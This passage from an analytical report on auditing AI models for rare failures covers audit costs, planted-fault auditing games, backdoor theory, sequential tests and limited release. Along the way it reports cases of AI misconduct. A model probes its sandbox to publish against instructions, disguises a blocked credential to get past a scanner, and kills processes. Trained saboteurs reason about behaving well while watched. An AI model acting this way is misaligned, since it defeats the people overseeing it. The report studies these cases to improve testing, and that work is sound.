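BLOOM-WILT reports that a baseline run with 100 scenarios, eight rounds and three exchanges per conversation took about 50 minutes on a workstation with two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. The run produced 800 conversations and 2,400 answers from the target model. At an assumed price of $1 per card per hour, it would cost less than $2.

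These were small models and short conversations. Petri transcripts often contain tens of thousands of tokens, and the auditor and the target must each process the conversation again at every turn. For a transcript of 30,000 tokens over 20 turns, each would read about 300,000 tokens, and the judge would read the transcript once. At the earlier assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the conversation would cost about $4.

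At that price, the 240 conversations in the sabotage scenario would cost just under $1,000, and the 555 conversations with each target in Anthropic's first audit about $2,200. One audit conversation costs as much as 400 of the short exchanges priced earlier, so it has to find failures 400 times as often to find as many per dollar.

Giving the auditor more time doesn't always help. In a pilot test with Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, Anthropic found that letting it reason at length before acting took two to three times as long and brought no measurable improvement.

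The tools save much more of the researchers' time. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, but rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. Gupta and colleagues designed and ran their four Bloom tests in a few days. People still have to read the most serious transcripts, as Lynch and colleagues did before choosing their cases.

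### No comparison with deployment-scale sampling

None of these studies compares an auditing agent with deployment-scale sampling on the same failures. BLOOM-WILT's 30 wins were against another auditor, and its self-harm tests compare it with other ways of searching or altering answers. Burzyński and colleagues compare three ways of training an investigator. Gupta and colleagues checked that Bloom ranks four Claude models by how much they favour themselves in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test.

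The closest evidence comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who found that replayed WildChat conversations and Petri produced nearly the same ranking of 11 models. But their comparison used overall scores, and two methods can rank models the same way while finding entirely different faults. Tests with planted faults, such as those in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, have a known answer, but researchers chose the fault.

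Auditing agents could be compared directly with OpenAI's deployment simulation. OpenAI knows how often 20 kinds of failure occur in real use, and it knows about GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. A team unaware of these results could audit GPT-5.1 with Petri or Bloom. Comparing the findings would show which failures each method misses, and the bills would show what each discovery cost. Without such a test, claims that auditors find rare failures more cheaply rest on plausible reasoning and comparisons between auditors.

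### Would the model really give this answer?

BLOOM-WILT is meant to find examples that the unmodified model would have produced, because a developer can use those to diagnose a fault or train against it. The supporting evidence is that the unmodified model gives the tokens of the tilted answers at least as high an average probability as those of ordinary Bloom answers. This shows that the text is fluent and typical of the model, but not how often the model would fail.

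Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal 99.99% of the time and with "Sure" 0.01% of the time, and each of the next 199 tokens has a probability of 50% in either case. The average token probability is then 50.2% for the refusal and 49.8% for the harmful answer, even though the model gives harmful answers only once in 10,000 attempts. Both averages would barely change if the chance of "Sure" fell to one in a billion.

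BLOOM-WILT's floor would exclude that answer because it rejects very unlikely tokens. In the self-harm test, its lowest token probability was about 1.2%, compared with about 2 in 100,000 for Bloom's best attempts. This is a real improvement, but an answer with several moderately unlikely tokens can still be very unlikely overall. If an answer depends on the model continuing in the harmful direction at ten points, with a 10% chance at each, the chance of it doing so at all ten is one in 10 billion. The average token probability would still be about 48%.

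The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers, and there may be an enormous number of them, so the probability of one complete answer isn't enough to estimate it. With a typical token probability of 40%, a particular 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, and harmless answers have similarly tiny probabilities.

A developer can measure the elicitation probability of an auditor's message by giving the message to the unmodified model many times. If 1,000 answers contain no failure, the probability is probably below 0.3%, even if the tilted answer looked natural. For longer conversations, the developer has to start again from the first message, because the target's earlier replies were also tilted and the last question may depend on replies that the unmodified model would hardly ever write.

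LogitTilt could also serve as a proposal model for importance sampling, because it already calculates the probabilities needed for the weights. This would require removing the floor, which rules out some harmful answers that the original model can give. BLOOM-WILT doesn't report importance-sampling estimates.

Tilting could be especially misleading in the case of the misspelt medicine. With a prompt that asks for dangerous medical advice, the altered model might give a wrong dose for almost any drug. The tester would see many failures but no sign that the original model gives a wrong dose only for one misspelling.

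### From a plausible example to a rate

An audit doesn't measure how often users create the scenario it tests, so the failure rate in use is unknown even when the unmodified model repeats the failure reliably. Nobody has measured how many agent tasks resemble the sabotage scenario. If one in 10,000 did, Gemini's 11 hidden changes in 20 runs would imply about one hidden change per 18,000 tasks. If one in 10 million did, the rate would be about one per 18 million.

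Lynch and colleagues also warn against using their figures as rates because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models may look safer partly because nobody adjusted the scenario for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, so its behaviour in real work could differ.

Choosing the most striking scenario can also inflate its measured failure rate. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 20 times each, and the model fails 10% of the time in all of them. By chance, the worst-looking scenario will probably show at least six failures, or 30%. To get a fair estimate, the tester has to run that scenario again and count only the new runs.

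An elicitation rate depends on the auditor and the settings as well as the target model. Gupta and colleagues had several auditors use the same scenarios to test a model instructed to become more and more cheerful. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher than the normal model, but with GPT-5 as the auditor, it scored only one point higher. Changing how much the auditor reasoned also changed the order in which Bloom ranked some Claude models for favouring themselves. BLOOM-WILT also produced different safety rankings from Bloom.

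*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that Petri's auditor invents different files, users and tool results each time it runs the same seed instruction. This variety can help it find failures, but makes it hard to tell which detail caused a change in behaviour.

In the first version of Petri, auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Recent versions try to make the scenarios more like real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for the target model to recognise. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding products, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their own system prompts and tools.

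More realistic test scenarios make the model more likely to behave as it would in real use, but they don't show how often those scenarios come up. For scenarios that already occur, a developer can estimate their frequency by running a classifier on logged conversations, as in stratified sampling.

Inventing the scenarios is harder to automate. Anthropic found that the models it used in 2025 were good at varying a seed instruction but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, so people supplied most of the ideas for Petri's scenarios.

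## What does a search that finds nothing show?

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that nobody thought of the right scenario. A random sample with no failures is easier to interpret, because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of any failure the judge can recognise, including failures nobody anticipated.

A clean search gives no such limit, because its queries don't represent real use. It only lowers the probability that the model has the failure type. How much it lowers that probability depends on the search's sensitivity, which is the chance that it finds the failure type if the model has it.

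### What a clean search does to the odds

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model sometimes hides unauthorised changes to files, and an audit finds this behaviour in 60% of the models that have it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the fault. The audit would catch 120 of them and miss 80, and the 800 models without the fault would also pass. Of the 880 models that pass, 80 have the fault, so a clean audit lowers the chance that the model has it from 20% to about 9%.

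This is Bayes' rule. With a prior probability π and a sensitivity s,

P(fault | clean search) = π(1 − s) ÷ (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

| Sensitivity of the search | Chance of the fault after a clean search (20% before) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

The result is the chance that the fault exists, not how often users would encounter it. It also depends on the prior, which is usually a guess. A developer who started at 50% would still put the chance at 29% after the same audit.

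A second clean search with 60% sensitivity would lower the 9% chance to about 4% if its misses were independent of the first search's misses. If both searches used the same auditor and similar scenarios, they would tend to miss the same faults, and the chance would stay closer to 9%.

The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general version that compares how often unsafe and safe models pass. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign of adaptive attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a clean result divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If the false alarm rate on safe models is 85% instead, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. The attack success rate on unsafe models is the same in both cases, so a developer can't judge the value of a clean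 result from that rate alone.

Kaur also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repeat has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

To measure sensitivity, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the fault.

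### Hiding a fault for auditors to find

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's game of March 2025, three of four human teams discovered that the model had a hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward system. With only four teams, this result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. People can't replay the same game to narrow that range once they know the answer.

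Anthropic therefore gave the game to language models in July 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and that it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each agent had an independent 13% chance, four would be enough to find the aim 43% of the time, provided someone could recognise the right answer. So the agents' misses probably overlapped, or the pooling lost some correct answers. The 42% may also be optimistic, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent.

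A second agent, which holds hundreds of parallel chats with the target, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. That result is consistent with a sensitivity between 40% and 89%, and a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts. A third agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, so it is useful only when the developer already suspects that behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

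### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench has a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through fictional documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing.

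An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools and counted a run as a success if any guess was right. In the last column below, an unsuccessful run counts as a clean search, and the prior is again 20%.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate | Chance of the fault after a miss |
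|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 14% |
| Many generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% | 10% |
| Many generated prompts for the target to write as a user | 53.2% | 10% |
| Many generated openings for the target's answers | 51.6% | 11% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% | 15% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% | 16% |

These rates are not quite the sensitivity a developer needs, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and always made ten guesses. It never had to decide whether a model was clean. All 56 models in AuditBench are altered, so it doesn't measure false alarms either.

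Success rates also varied widely around these averages. The agent with only ordinary chat identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 on one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. A miss would lower a 20% prior probability that the behaviour is present to 1.5% in the first case and 19% in the second. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

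A better tool can change these figures considerably. *AuditBench*'s honesty steering made the agent worse, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with an improved version. This result covers only models trained on fictional documents, for which generated texts had already reached success rates of 83% to 87%.

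The agent often missed a behaviour even when it had the evidence. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. The agent never used basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Giving an auditor more tools therefore doesn't necessarily make its failure to find a behaviour stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent.

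*AuditBench* gives no price per run. At the $25 per million output tokens assumed earlier, the agent's own output would cost about 63 cents a run. The whole experiment took 11,648 runs across 13 sets of tools, so that output alone would cost about $7,300. Measuring an audit's sensitivity can therefore cost far more than running the audit once, although a developer can reuse the result as long as the auditor and the models stay similar.

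### A blind test of a real audit

Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seed instructions. At the earlier estimate of $4 per conversation, that many would cost around $8,400. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results.

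The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent, but the auditor left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. A developer who read only the summary would have wrongly concluded that the search had found no sabotage in those two models.

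Three successes out of three are consistent with a sensitivity as low as 37%. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance, which can look like honest mistakes, to be much harder to catch.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planting a fault may make it unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, which could help an auditor. Their training against confession makes the fault harder to detect. According to Anthropic, models trained on fictional documents admitted their behaviour on more than half of the test prompts without this training, and on under 2% with the stronger form of it. A model that gives wrong doses by accident hasn't been trained against confessing, but it may have nothing to confess because it doesn't represent the answers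 as wrong.

The method of planting can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models' written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's, and their general chat quality had fallen by about 14%. Retraining them with a different method repaired much of this damage.

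In a second collection of 19 models, one interpretability tool found the planted behaviour more easily in models that had kept more of their general ability. Loss of general ability can therefore make an audit look less sensitive than it would be on an undamaged model, while traces of narrow training can make it look more sensitive. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the altered model's weights with the original's, which keeps the planted behaviour but makes the model more like one a company might release.

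Some planted behaviours may be too weak for a fair test. An auditor shouldn't be penalised for missing a behaviour that the model hardly has. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench's smaller models and used only seven that clearly showed their behaviour.

Planted behaviours differ from rare failures most in how often they occur. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each planted behaviour with 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and many behaviours appeared in a large share of them. None of these experiments planted a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. An audit's success rate on flattery or sabotage is therefore weak evidence of its chance of finding the misspelt medicine failure, and that chance could be close to zero.

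### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

A developer can also learn how sensitive its tests are from failures that appear after testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method.

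In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a check on single actions could easily miss the plan.

If the escape always takes about an hour, a 30-minute test can't detect it, even if repeated a million times. More rollouts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but finding this failure requires longer ones.

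OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The outcome was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

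OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It didn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the remaining failure rate. The new tests should make these failures easier to catch, but how well they detect other kinds is unknown.

### Why searches miss, and what testers can do about it

A tester may never imagine the situation that triggers a fault. Replaying real conversations helps if users have already created that situation. Kane and colleagues propose another method, which requires the tester to name the behaviour but not its trigger. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small part of the trainable weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it in all contexts faster than a model without it.

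They first tested this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks did not distinguish the two models in a pair, but the brief training did.

The method also worked on a natural fault. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the weights brought the false claims to 64% of the level reached by training all the weights, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The method needs a comparison with other models or behaviours, and Kane and colleagues haven't tested it against other methods in a realistic audit. It may also work better for general tendencies than for a single wrong fact, such as an incorrect dose for one medicine.

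Sometimes the auditor has the right idea but uses the wrong kind of input. In AuditBench, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the target write users' messages, the target often wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the milder training against confession. It is sensible to try several input formats and to compare test queries with logs. Kaur found that the prompts in two benchmarks of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' queries. However, the users' queries were ordinary ones, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

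New tools and longer tasks create situations that old logs and tests don't contain. Testers can give the model the same tools and working time that it will have after release, but they can't foresee every use. OpenAI responds by starting with limited, closely monitored access that it can pause. This approach finds some failures by letting them happen, so it is suitable only where staff can contain the damage.

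Users who adapt their attacks may find failures that testers missed, both because they are skilled and because there are many of them. If each campaign independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that five test campaigns all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attackers succeeds. Testers can repeat whole campaigns with different people and auditing models. Once an attack has succeeded after release, they can add it to their tests.

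A model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a saboteur wondered whether a request was a test and reasoned that refusing it would build trust for later sabotage. The auditor could read this reasoning, so it caught the model anyway. Realistic scenarios and replayed conversations make audits harder to recognise. The positive control should also be able to recognise tests, because sensitivity measured on a model that never suspects a test will be too high for one that does. Treutlein and colleagues list such saboteurs as future work.

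### Triggers designed to be impossible to find

Any search also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues show how a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its output when the input contains a secret trigger. The construction uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid trigger, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of querying will reveal the backdoor. For certain training methods, even a tester who can inspect the weights and training data can't detect it.

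This result is serious for anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust. It doesn't show that accidental failures are equally well hidden, because an accidental failure has no secret key and nobody designed it to resist detection.

Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the limit doesn't even cover every deliberate backdoor. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with a simple secret rule and did no better than chance with a cryptographically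 hard one.

Kaneko's argument assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, but finding the first one can be difficult. It also covers rules taught through labels, while an accidental failure may come from how a model extends its training to unfamiliar inputs. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that accidental failures are easy to find, though they are often difficult to find for more ordinary reasons. A tester who suspected that misspellings cause wrong doses could ask the model about 2,000 medicines, using 50 spellings of each. At one cent per exchange, the 100,000 answers would cost $1,000, plus the cost of checking the doses.

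## How should a fixed testing budget be divided?

Testing misspelt medicine names costs $1,000. A developer could spend the same amount replaying 100,000 real conversations, which might reveal a failure nobody suspected. To choose between the two, the developer needs the price of each kind of test and an estimate of how likely each is to find a failure.

### What each test costs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, lists $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Batches that can wait are half price, which gives the $5 and $25 assumed earlier. At the batch price, a rollout that reads 600 tokens and writes 300 costs about one cent. The token counts here are assumptions. A developer running its own model pays its computing costs, not the list price.

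A judgement can cost far less than a rollout or far more. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 5 cents per million tokens read and 25 cents per million written when requests are batched. If the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 50, a million judgements cost about $90. The same million would cost about $360 with GPT-5.6 Luna, without a batch discount and after the price cut of roughly 80% reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

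But Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the judge. If such a judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at $14 per million, OpenAI's listed price for GPT-5.3, each judgement costs about three cents. Checking one answer separately for 20 kinds of failure then costs about 60 cents, or 60 times as much as generating the answer. On a small budget, only the two-stage checking described earlier is affordable.

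If GPT-6 Astra is the target and Claude Opus 5.5 is both auditor and judge, an auditor conversation of three short exchanges costs about 20 cents. One of 20 turns and 30,000 tokens costs about $2, half the earlier estimate, mainly because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed.

### When is searching cheaper?

If a rollout costs c and fails with probability p, plain sampling costs c/p on average to find one failure. If an auditor conversation costs k times as much and produces the failure with probability h, searching costs kc/h. Searching is therefore cheaper when

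h > k × p

With k = 20 and p = 10⁻⁶, h has to exceed only 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one conversation in 50,000.

| Failure rate in ordinary use | Cost of one failure by plain sampling | Hit rate a 20-cent conversation must exceed | Hit rate a $2 conversation must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 | 20% | Impossible (200%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | 2% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
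| 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Searching for common failures wastes money, especially when staff time for writing scenarios is included. The case for searching is stronger for agents. If an ordinary agent task costs $1 and an auditor adds another $1, a task with an auditor costs only twice as much as an ordinary one (k = 2).

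The weakness of this rule is that h may be zero. An auditor that never misspells a medicine will not find the wrong dose in any number of conversations. Let r be the chance that the search's scenarios include the trigger at all. The sensitivity of a search with n conversations is then

r × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

which can never exceed r, however much the developer spends. Plain sampling on representative queries has no such ceiling.

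Suppose r is 35.5%, the success rate of the AuditBench agent that used only ordinary chat, and h is one in 1,000 when the scenarios include the trigger. For a failure with a rate of one in a million, spending $1,000 on searching gives a 35% chance of finding it, compared with 9.5% for plain sampling. With $10,000, the chance is still about 35% for searching but rises to 63% for plain sampling. Plain sampling becomes more likely to find the failure at about $4,400.

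At the start, searching gives a better chance per dollar than plain sampling only if r × h exceeds k × p. If r were 1%, plain sampling would be better from the first dollar. Each clean conversation lowers r, the probability that the scenarios include the trigger. In the example, r falls from 35.5% to 2% after about 3,300 clean conversations, which cost $660. The next dollar is then better spent on plain sampling or on scenarios based on a different idea. Nobody knows r or h for an undiscovered failure, so the rule is most useful for showing how quickly a search that finds nothing stops being worth its price.

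### Dividing $10,000

A million plain rollouts cost about $10,000. The table shows one way to divide that sum, assuming that the developer finds four failure types.

| Step | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recent traffic | $4,000 | 400,000 conversations |
| Search for rare failures | $2,000 | 5,000 short auditor conversations and 500 long ones |
| Estimate the rate of each type | $1,000 | 10,000 rollouts per type, and a classifier run on 10 million logged queries |
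| Forecast the worst queries | $1,000 | 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, for the most serious type |
| Recheck after a fix | $2,000 | 30,000 rollouts per type, and 80,000 replayed conversations |

Replay comes first because it requires no guess about what might go wrong. OpenAI points out that replay's coverage grows with computing power rather than with the labour of writing new tests. With 400,000 replayed conversations, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 133,000 conversations. If an audit needs ten cases to recognise a new failure type, the failure must occur about once in 25,000 conversations for the same chance of success. Spending the whole budget on replay would make these detectable rates only 2.5 times lower. Long conversations would raise them, because a history of 10,000 tokens adds five cents to each replay and cuts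 the number of replays to about 70,000.

Anything odd that appears once or twice in the replay is a good starting point for the search. The 5,000 short conversations have a 95% chance of producing a failure that occurs in one of every 1,700 conversations, provided the scenarios include its trigger. Someone then has to check the conversations the judge flags. If it flags 2% of all 5,500 and each takes ten minutes, that is 18 hours of work, or $1,800 at an assumed $100 an hour.

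Human review time is better spent checking some kinds of transcript at higher rates than others. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) considers how to choose the best of several systems using a biased LLM judge and few human checks. Its method concentrates the checks on cases where the judge is unreliable and on systems with similar scores, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven checking.

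Dividing the budget saves the most in rate estimation. Suppose the search turns up a kind of query on which the model fails 1% of the time. Running 10,000 variations then gives about 100 failures. If the classifier's results show that this kind makes up one in 100,000 logged queries, the failure rate in use is one in 10 million. This estimate has a standard error of about 14%, provided the variations resemble real queries and a stronger judge has removed the classifier's false alarms. Plain sampling would need a billion rollouts, or $10 million, for a standard error of 10%. For the misspelt medicine, the developer could simply search the logs for the misspelling.

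The forecast also becomes easier once the developer has described the kind of query. If one query in 100,000 is of that kind, a service that receives three billion messages a day gets 30,000 of them daily. A forecast from 1,000 such queries then has to extend only 30-fold, which is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The forecast would show whether some wording is likely to make the model fail almost every time.

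After the fix, 30,000 rollouts on new wordings without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 for this kind of query. Multiplying that limit by the query's share of traffic gives an overall rate of at most one in a billion, or three failures a day. Ruling out a higher overall rate by plain sampling would cost $30 million. However, the $300 test does not cover other kinds of query that cause the same failure, and the fix may have caused new problems, so the last $800 is spent on another replay.

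### When to stop

Fixing a failure often takes several attempts. If a developer repeats a test at 95% confidence after each attempt, a series of five useless fixes has a 23% chance of passing at least once. Extending a single test after it finds failures also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million and plans three million rollouts, but extends the test to 4.7 million after one failure and to 6.3 million after two. Each of these tests would be valid if chosen in advance, but together they pass a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million 9% of the time, not 5%.

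Stopping at the first failure is fine for finding an example, but it biases the estimated failure rate upward. If the first failure comes at rollout N, the obvious estimate is 1/N. For a true rate of one in a million, this estimate is about 14 times too high on average, because a failure that happens to come early makes it very large.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that an auditor can stop at any time. The auditor bets imaginary money against the claim that the model is accurate enough on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. After each answer, the auditor may choose a new group to examine.

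Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is only 50%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. If the group's accuracy is 85%, the gains and losses cancel on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever grows 20-fold to 5%, no matter how the auditor chooses groups or when they stop. The auditor can therefore report a fault as soon as the money reaches 20 times its starting amount. If the true accuracy is 50%, this typically takes about ten answers.

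A pass is harder to justify. Zhou and colleagues prove that no such test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance, because the auditor might still find a fault with the remaining budget. Once the budget is used up, a second bet tests whether the auditor is still failing to find a fault. The pass covers the whole model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any fault that exists.

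In one experiment, a simulated model answered 448 graduate-level science questions with its accuracy in chemistry deliberately lowered. An auditor that learned from each answer found the fault much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often passed the faulty model. An auditor that already knew the fault was in chemistry needed 15 to 25 answers to detect it. In a second experiment, on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, the learning auditor concentrated on the categories with the lowest accuracy.

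Zhou and colleagues report valid conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some cases. Savings can be larger when the alternative is a large fixed sample. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González and colleagues detected violations of a mathematical privacy guarantee with a few hundred examples instead of 50,000. Neither result concerns rare failures. A fault that affects one query in a million is far below the 5% limit, and no stopping rule can detect it before it appears in a test.

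Betting can still make a long test more flexible, because the tester can check the results after every rollout. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, the tester can bet that it is one in five million. Each clean rollout then increases the tester's money very slightly, and each failure divides it by five. A test with no failures reaches the 20-fold target after 3.7 million rollouts, compared with three million for the fixed test, and each failure adds another two million. A model with a true rate of one in a million or higher has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. A model with a true rate of one in five million will eventually pass, after 6.3 million rollouts on average.

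### Limited release as a larger test

A developer can also release the model to a small share of users and monitor it, which samples its behavior on real queries with real tools. If a service with three billion messages a day sends 1% of them to the new model, the sample grows by 30 million a day. The service would have answered those messages anyway, so the developer pays extra only to judge the answers, about $5,000 a day with Haiku 5.5 at the ordinary price. Simulating the same number of short exchanges would cost $300,000.

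Suppose the failure rate is one in 10 million and the monitor catches half of the failures. The model will fail about three times a day, and the monitor will catch its first failure after 16 hours on average. By then, an average of two failures will have reached users. In general, a monitor that catches a share d of failures will catch its first after an average of 1/d failures, including the one it catches.

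The monitor catches its first failure after two failures on average, whatever the size of the release. With a full release, that happens within about ten minutes. Release size does affect how many more failures occur before the developer responds. If a response takes a day, the limited release causes three more failures and the full release 300. A slow response is therefore a strong reason to keep the release small. A weak monitor is dangerous at any release size, because one that catches 1% of failures will miss about 99 on average before it catches one.

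Monitoring is a test that staff check every day, so ordinary confidence limits fail here too. *WATCH* applies a related betting test to systems already in use.

The choice of users affects which failures a limited release can reveal. OpenAI's limited release of its long-running model went to its own staff, who are easy to reach and have agreed to the company's rules. But a few thousand employees are unlikely to use a regional spelling of an uncommon medicine. A random sample of the public is more likely to, but it includes people who don't know they are taking part in a test.

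### Which failures can be left for users to find?

OpenAI defends limited release by arguing that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and the failures its own staff found support this. The realistic alternative is often a full release, which exposes more people to any remaining failures. Waiting also does harm if the old model makes mistakes that the new one would avoid.

But the developer saves money while other people bear the harm, including some who never chose to use the model. OpenAI couldn't undo the effects of its model's contest entry, which six later record-breaking entries cited. That did little harm, but a leaked password or a recipe for a weapon would be equally hard to take back. Some failures also leave no sign in the conversation. A patient who takes a wrong dose may never report it, so the monitor's real detection rate could be close to zero.

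The cost model can compare plain sampling with a limited release. Finding a failure with a rate of one in 10 million costs about $100,000 by plain sampling. A limited release whose monitor catches half of the failures finds it after two failures on average, so it is cheaper overall if each failure does less than $50,000 of harm. For a rate of one in a billion, the limit rises to $5 million. By this reasoning, the rarer a failure is, the more harm each case may do to users, and for rare enough failures a limited release would count as cheaper even if it caused deaths. The model also ignores failures that happen while the developer responds to the detected one, and it assumes that someone can put a price on the harm, so it should not be used to decide severe cases.

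Whether anyone can undo the damage is a better guide.

| | Someone can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Acceptable with monitoring, for example calculator hacking | Acceptable among people who have agreed to the risk, for example publishing an unfinished result |
| Severe | Acceptable only with working backups and human approval, for example deleting cloud data | Not acceptable, for example a fatal dose or usable instructions for a chemical weapon |

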